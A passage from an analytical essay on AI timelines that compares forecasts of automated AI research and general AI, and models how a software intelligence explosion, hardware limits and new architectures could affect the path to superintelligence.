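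That calculation treats the threefold gain as independent of compute. If efficiency grew only with scale, at the rate in the table, hardware improving 1.4-fold a year would give a tenfold increase about every five years. So the disagreement is largely about whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

Recent evidence suggests that progress is coming from sources other than scale. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent inventions do. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, as confident that the company's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks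 to further progress. However, compute may still have contributed at its usual pace, and because it kept growing, this evidence can't show what would happen if that growth slowed.

### The AI Futures Project

The earliest dates among well-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group predicts milestones in the automation of AI research, so its dates aren't directly comparable with forecasts of general AI.

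*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All the dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
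| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They based these on three indicators: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest method uses the last. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, and that the extra speed (the factor minus one) doubles every five months. If an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, the extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

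This calculation has no separate term for a new architecture. A trend in programmers' speed includes the effects of inventions made during the measurement period, so extending it assumes that similar inventions will keep coming. That is reasonable for improvements like reasoning training, which have arrived every few years. It is less reasonable if AI completely lacks a necessary ability, because progress can stay on trend until the only work left requires that ability.

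The AI Futures Project takes slower growth in compute into account in its forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to reduce the pace further, before counting any help from AI. In a reply to a reader, the project says this slower growth is one reason its forecasts have long tails. Lifland's 90% date, for example, is 40 years after his median.

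#### The November update

AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work and outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to or beyond general AI. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

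The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then extended the trends using several methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A version of their full model adjusted to match METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

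This evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to know by how much. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a new architecture contributed to the unpublished models.

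Other forecasters reacted less strongly. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Naam thinks such forecasts overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam's data come mainly from OpenAI and Google, and METR's mainly from Anthropic, so differences between the companies could explain some of the disagreement.

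Much of this surprised even people with short timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. It is one of the few forecasts that treat such breakthroughs explicitly. The trend has since become steeper, but no published architectural breakthrough explains the change, so a forecaster who waited for a new architecture before shortening timelines would have missed it.

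### Panels, surveys and prediction sites

Forecasts that collect many people's opinions give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, when AI will be able to do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

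The condition makes the forecast look earlier than it is. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median would therefore be around 2057, though this is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

The panel's dates come from the middle of 2026, before the autumn's results and METR's report. The track record of such panels also suggests that these dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility,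 so he isn't a neutral judge, but he found that his own predictions were too slow as well. Still, forecasting 18 months of benchmark scores is different from forecasting when AI will be able to do nearly all office work, so the errors in the first kind of forecast don't show how large the errors in the second are.

In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this definition both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so a system that could do most remote work might fail, while one that couldn't carry out long projects or make scientific discoveries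 could pass. Metaculus users also seem to be unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave only a 25% chance of such a system by 2048.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys machine-learning researchers about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. The 2023 answers are now three years old and predate reasoning models, so they are of little use as a current forecast.

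| Source | Made in | What has to happen | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Turing test, exams, programming and a model car | None | 50% by October 2032 |
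| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | AI does nearly all non-physical work, and most panellists agree | It happens before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |

The last three ask for dates or probabilities, without a separate question about architecture. Many respondents probably allowed some time for new inventions, since most researchers in the AAAI's 2025 survey doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough for general AI. Nobody can tell how much time, so adjusting their forecasts for a plateau could count the same doubt twice. A survey could avoid this by asking each person for two dates, one assuming that current architectures are enough and one assuming they aren't.

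A reader who thinks the AI Futures Project has ignored the problem can adjust its forecast more simply. The middle of the group's range for the automation of white-collar work before 2028 is 50%. If that figure is based on the assumption that current architectures are enough, a reader who gives the assumption a 50% chance would lower the forecast to 25%, and one who gives it 10% would lower it to 5%. With a two-year lag, an invention that doesn't exist yet can't make up any of the difference before 2028. It can by 2032, which is why the same loss of confidence lowered the forecast in the earlier example only from 45% to 34%.

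## How does a plateau change forecasts of superintelligence?

If language models lead to general AI, a plateau in architecture makes a rapid jump from there to superintelligence less likely, because many of these models' past efficiency gains depended on growing amounts of hardware. If language models stall and a very different design replaces them, superintelligence could arrive later but more suddenly. Nobody has measured either effect well, and AI itself might end the plateau by finding better designs.

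### How software could improve itself

Once AI systems can do AI research, better software gives a company more or better AI researchers, which can improve the software further. If this loop accelerates progress without matching growth in hardware, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

Whether progress accelerates depends mainly on r, the returns to software research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI defines r so that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$. Efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

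Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, but the researchers work twice as fast. The time for one doubling, compared with the previous one, is

$$\frac{t_{n+1}}{t_n}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1, so each doubling is quicker than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

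| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 256 years | 512 years |
| 0.7 | 8 months | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 4 months | 8 days | 20 months |

At r = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would take less than 21 months. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, but efficiency could rise enormously first. At r = 0.7, AI keeps improving its software, but more and more slowly.

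Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so they can't tell us which of these to expect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the threshold. Other estimates of efficiency growth give very different answers if research effort still triples:

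| Efficiency gain per year | Where it comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach's experiments, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach's experiments, extended to the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Historical study of language models | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for all software, including data | 2.1 |

The dispute about how fast software has been improving therefore directly affects forecasts of superintelligence. Growth in research effort is also uncertain, and if it has been faster than threefold, every value in the last column is too high.

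### Could AI researchers do without more hardware?

The estimates of r come from a period when training compute grew rapidly. If much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat it. Ho thinks existing models of an intelligence explosion could therefore greatly overstate the importance of research effort.

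Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula for capability:

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, AI researchers have made the algorithms ten times better, but capability doesn't rise until the company adds compute, and the full benefit requires ten times as much compute. Real algorithms probably don't have such a sharp limit, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with compute, is a milder example of the same effect.

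Hardware also limits the search for better algorithms, because researchers need big experiments to tell which ideas still work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. A million AI researchers might therefore spend much of their time waiting for chips. An earlier attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for too few experiments was inconclusive.

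Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, and Forethought says this could "very plausibly block" an explosion. Progress would fade if r fell from 1.2 to 0.6, and would barely accelerate if r fell from 2.1 to 1.05.

Ho considers two replies to the hardware argument. The first is that AI systems doing research might find inventions that help a lot at the existing scale, or many smaller ones that add up. He expects this to be hard, since people would probably have found such inventions already, but he can't rule it out for AI systems far more capable than people. The second is that better data might drive an intelligence explosion without larger training runs, for example if AI built better environments for reinforcement learning.

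Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found designs that work best at large scale because companies kept buying more chips. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for designs that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is a reasonable objection to forecasting from the past, but hardly anyone has tested it at the frontier, where compute has always kept growing.

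Ho concludes that an explosion is possible but less likely than he thought before he looked into scale dependence. He gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would produce something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. In a 2025 forecasting study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%.

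An architectural plateau strengthens the hardware argument only for gains that require changes to the network's design. If data and post-training produced most of the recent progress, as the evidence since 2024 suggests, an intelligence explosion might not need a new architecture.

### Could a shortage of data stop it?

Better data may be harder to produce once AI is better than people. Filtering text and paying experts for demonstrations both copy skills people already have. Forethought argues that to go further, AI would have to either think for a long time to produce better demonstrations than any in its training data, or construct tasks that teach it to write better software than people have. Reinforcement learning already does some of this, so Forethought doesn't expect progress to stop at the human level.

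New architectures would have another drawback, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Current models understand the transformer because their training data include millions of explanations, discussions and pieces of code about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it. Models learn poorly from a few examples, so an AI that matched human researchers at working with transformers might be worse than humans at working with its own invention.

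AI companies could deal with the tax by generating large amounts of training material about each new technique, or by building models that need less of it. They could also avoid the tax by ignoring promising techniques that are too unfamiliar. The tax might therefore prolong an architectural plateau by giving AI researchers another reason to keep refining the design they know best.

Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion but not prevent it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. It reasons that they make every step harder by about the same amount. If every doubling in the r = 2 example takes 50% longer, each is still shorter than the last, but the first takes nine months instead of six and the upper limit on the total rises from about 20 months to about 31.

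This holds only if the handicap stays roughly constant. If good data became harder to make as AI moved further beyond human ability, r would fall and progress could fade. Forethought notes that data in many fields are already close to the level of top experts. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, that is some evidence that the effect is small, but nobody has observed progress far above that level.

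An explosion in AI research would also not immediately produce superintelligence, because AI research is largely programming, mathematics and experiments on computers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones.

Forethought thinks the gap would close quickly, because a system that is superhuman at AI research could invent a way to learn from little data. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That depends on companies sharing their data, which many now refuse to do, and on the new learning method working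 well outside the computer.

### A later but more sudden transition

Steven Byrnes, who credits learning algorithms with only modest gains since 2018, expects superintelligence to come from a completely different design. If he is right, the hardware argument says little about how fast the transition would be. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues as follows:

1. People can found companies, invent new sciences and learn unfamiliar jobs without outside help. Language models can't, and Byrnes doesn't think more scaling or training will change that.
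2. The human brain does these things with a learning algorithm simple enough to fit in the genome, so a comparable algorithm must exist.
3. The algorithm probably needs very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system to human level, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022.
4. Once such a system does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence should take little further work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

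He therefore expects the new design to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years, and possibly in almost no time. By contrast, he says, the *AI 2027* scenario assumes that crossing a similar gap takes millions of person-years of research. He doesn't think a sudden transition requires AI to improve itself, though self-improvement could make the transition even shorter.

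He has in mind a tiny amount of computing power. A thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute is about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which one graphics card performing 10¹⁴ operations per second could complete in about ten weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system, and the data centres built for language models could run huge numbers of copies.

Byrnes's main reason for the fourth step is that the algorithm should be fairly simple, so little would be left to work out once people had found it. He also compares the algorithm with AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Language models get much of their ability from imitating human text, so they became useful early but have less to copy as they approach the level of experts. Byrnes argues that a system that works everything out for itself would be useless for longer, but that whatever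 took it to human level would also take it past that level.

A plateau in language models could delay superintelligence and still leave the world with less warning of it. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that general AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. Someone who shares his view should expect superintelligence later than most people who think language models will lead to it, but with a much faster transition.

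Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagrees mainly about the speed. He expects researchers to find an inefficient version of any new design first, and to run it on far more hardware than the final version needs. He thinks someone would use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the early version with language models and let it learn from human text, which would make progress smoother.

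Byrnes replies that an early version could do only what language models already do, so it would seem impressive only when it was nearly finished. He also doubts that parts of a brain-like design would be useful when added to a language model. Another critic points out that evolution works through small improvements, so each of the brain's innovations should have been useful on its own. But engineers copying the brain might add its parts in a different order and find that nothing works until the last one is in place.

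Greenblatt also uses Go, one of AlphaZero's games, as evidence for a slower transition. He estimates that going from a skilled human player to far beyond the best one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. A company could provide that increase at once for a system that runs on a single graphics card, but it would be an enormous increase for one that already fills a data centre. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much hardware the first useful version would need. The history of AI supports Greenblatt's view here, since the leading systems have reached new abilities with large amounts of compute before anyone found ways to get the same abilities with less.

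He put the chance of the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 processors goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI, at about 3%. But he put the chance of a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and 20% before superintelligence. A forecast that only extends the trend for language models leaves out such a jump.

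### Could AI find the next architecture?

In July 2025, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and their partners presented ASI-Arch, a system of language-model agents that designs neural networks. One agent proposes a change and writes the code, another trains the network and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result. The system also uses earlier experiments and summaries of human research. It started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design, and ran 1,773 experiments, mostly with very small models.

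Its developers counted 106 of the resulting designs as improvements and tested promising ones with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The best designs beat DeltaNet by small margins. ASI-Evolve, a 2026 follow-up by the same group, reported that the largest lead averaged about one point across benchmarks.

This is good evidence that AI can carry out the whole cycle of proposing, building and testing an architecture, but much weaker evidence that AI can end the plateau. All the designs are variations on linear attention, and even the largest test used models about one-twentieth the size of those in the Qwen team's comparisons. The transformer was so valuable because its advantage grew with scale, and the developers didn't show this for any of the new designs.

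Testing so many designs also means that some will score well by chance. If none of the 1,773 were truly better than DeltaNet and their scores varied only by chance, about 40 would still beat it by at least two standard deviations. Retesting at a larger size helps to rule out these false positives, but only among the designs retested. The scoring also included a language model's rating, which may be higher for designs that merely sound original.

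The developers reported that the number of successful designs grew roughly in proportion to the compute they used. They presented this as a law of scientific discovery, but it also suggests that automated search needs a lot of hardware. Finding twice as many small improvements would take twice as many chips, or twice as long.

Later tests suggest that the returns to such searches can fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one kind of task, and newer agents could do better.

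*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly strip the low branches but may not be able to reach the high ones. Better architectures may be on the high branches, because finding out whether a new architecture scales takes many expensive training runs, while a program can check in minutes whether a piece of code runs faster.

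If AI improves only some parts of the process, the rest can limit the total gain. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute in training, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Making that step ten times as efficient would make training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step used no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress could then speed up for a while and slow again, unless AI also learned to improve the other step.

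### How much AI research has AI automated?

AI companies have published several measures of how much they use AI in their own work, and all have risen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from under 5% to 80%. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of how much the median OpenAI researcher spends on AI.

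| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic code written by Claude | Under 5% | 80% |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much by mid-2026 |
| Research decisions where Claude did better than Anthropic's researchers | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Daily AI spending by the median OpenAI researcher | Near $0, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 |
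| Anthropic AI research that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to better research, and high spending shows only that researchers find the tools worth paying for. The last row is the most relevant, but it comes from an index that Anthropic calculates using ratings from its own models. People also still supervise the work.

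Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration. Even a doubling wouldn't show that an explosion had begun, because progress can speed up once and then continue at the new rate.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop. They multiply r by how strongly research responds to better AI, and by how strongly AI capability responds to better software. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. They take r as 1, and use 6.5 for the last factor, which means that tenfold better software adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point must then raise research productivity by at least

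$$\frac{1}{1\times 6.5}\approx 15\%$$

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%, since $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$. The loop is therefore below the threshold even with the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They also expect that the effect of each point is increasing.

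The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software improves. With Ho's tenfold rate instead of the threefold rate, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain per point would be enough. But if the true speed-up is only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, each point adds about 4%, which is below both thresholds. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the paper, call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

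AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how fast their training efficiency improves, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and how much of the technical progress comes from AI. Measuring efficiency at several fixed amounts of training compute would be especially useful, because it would show how much progress continues when hardware stops growing.
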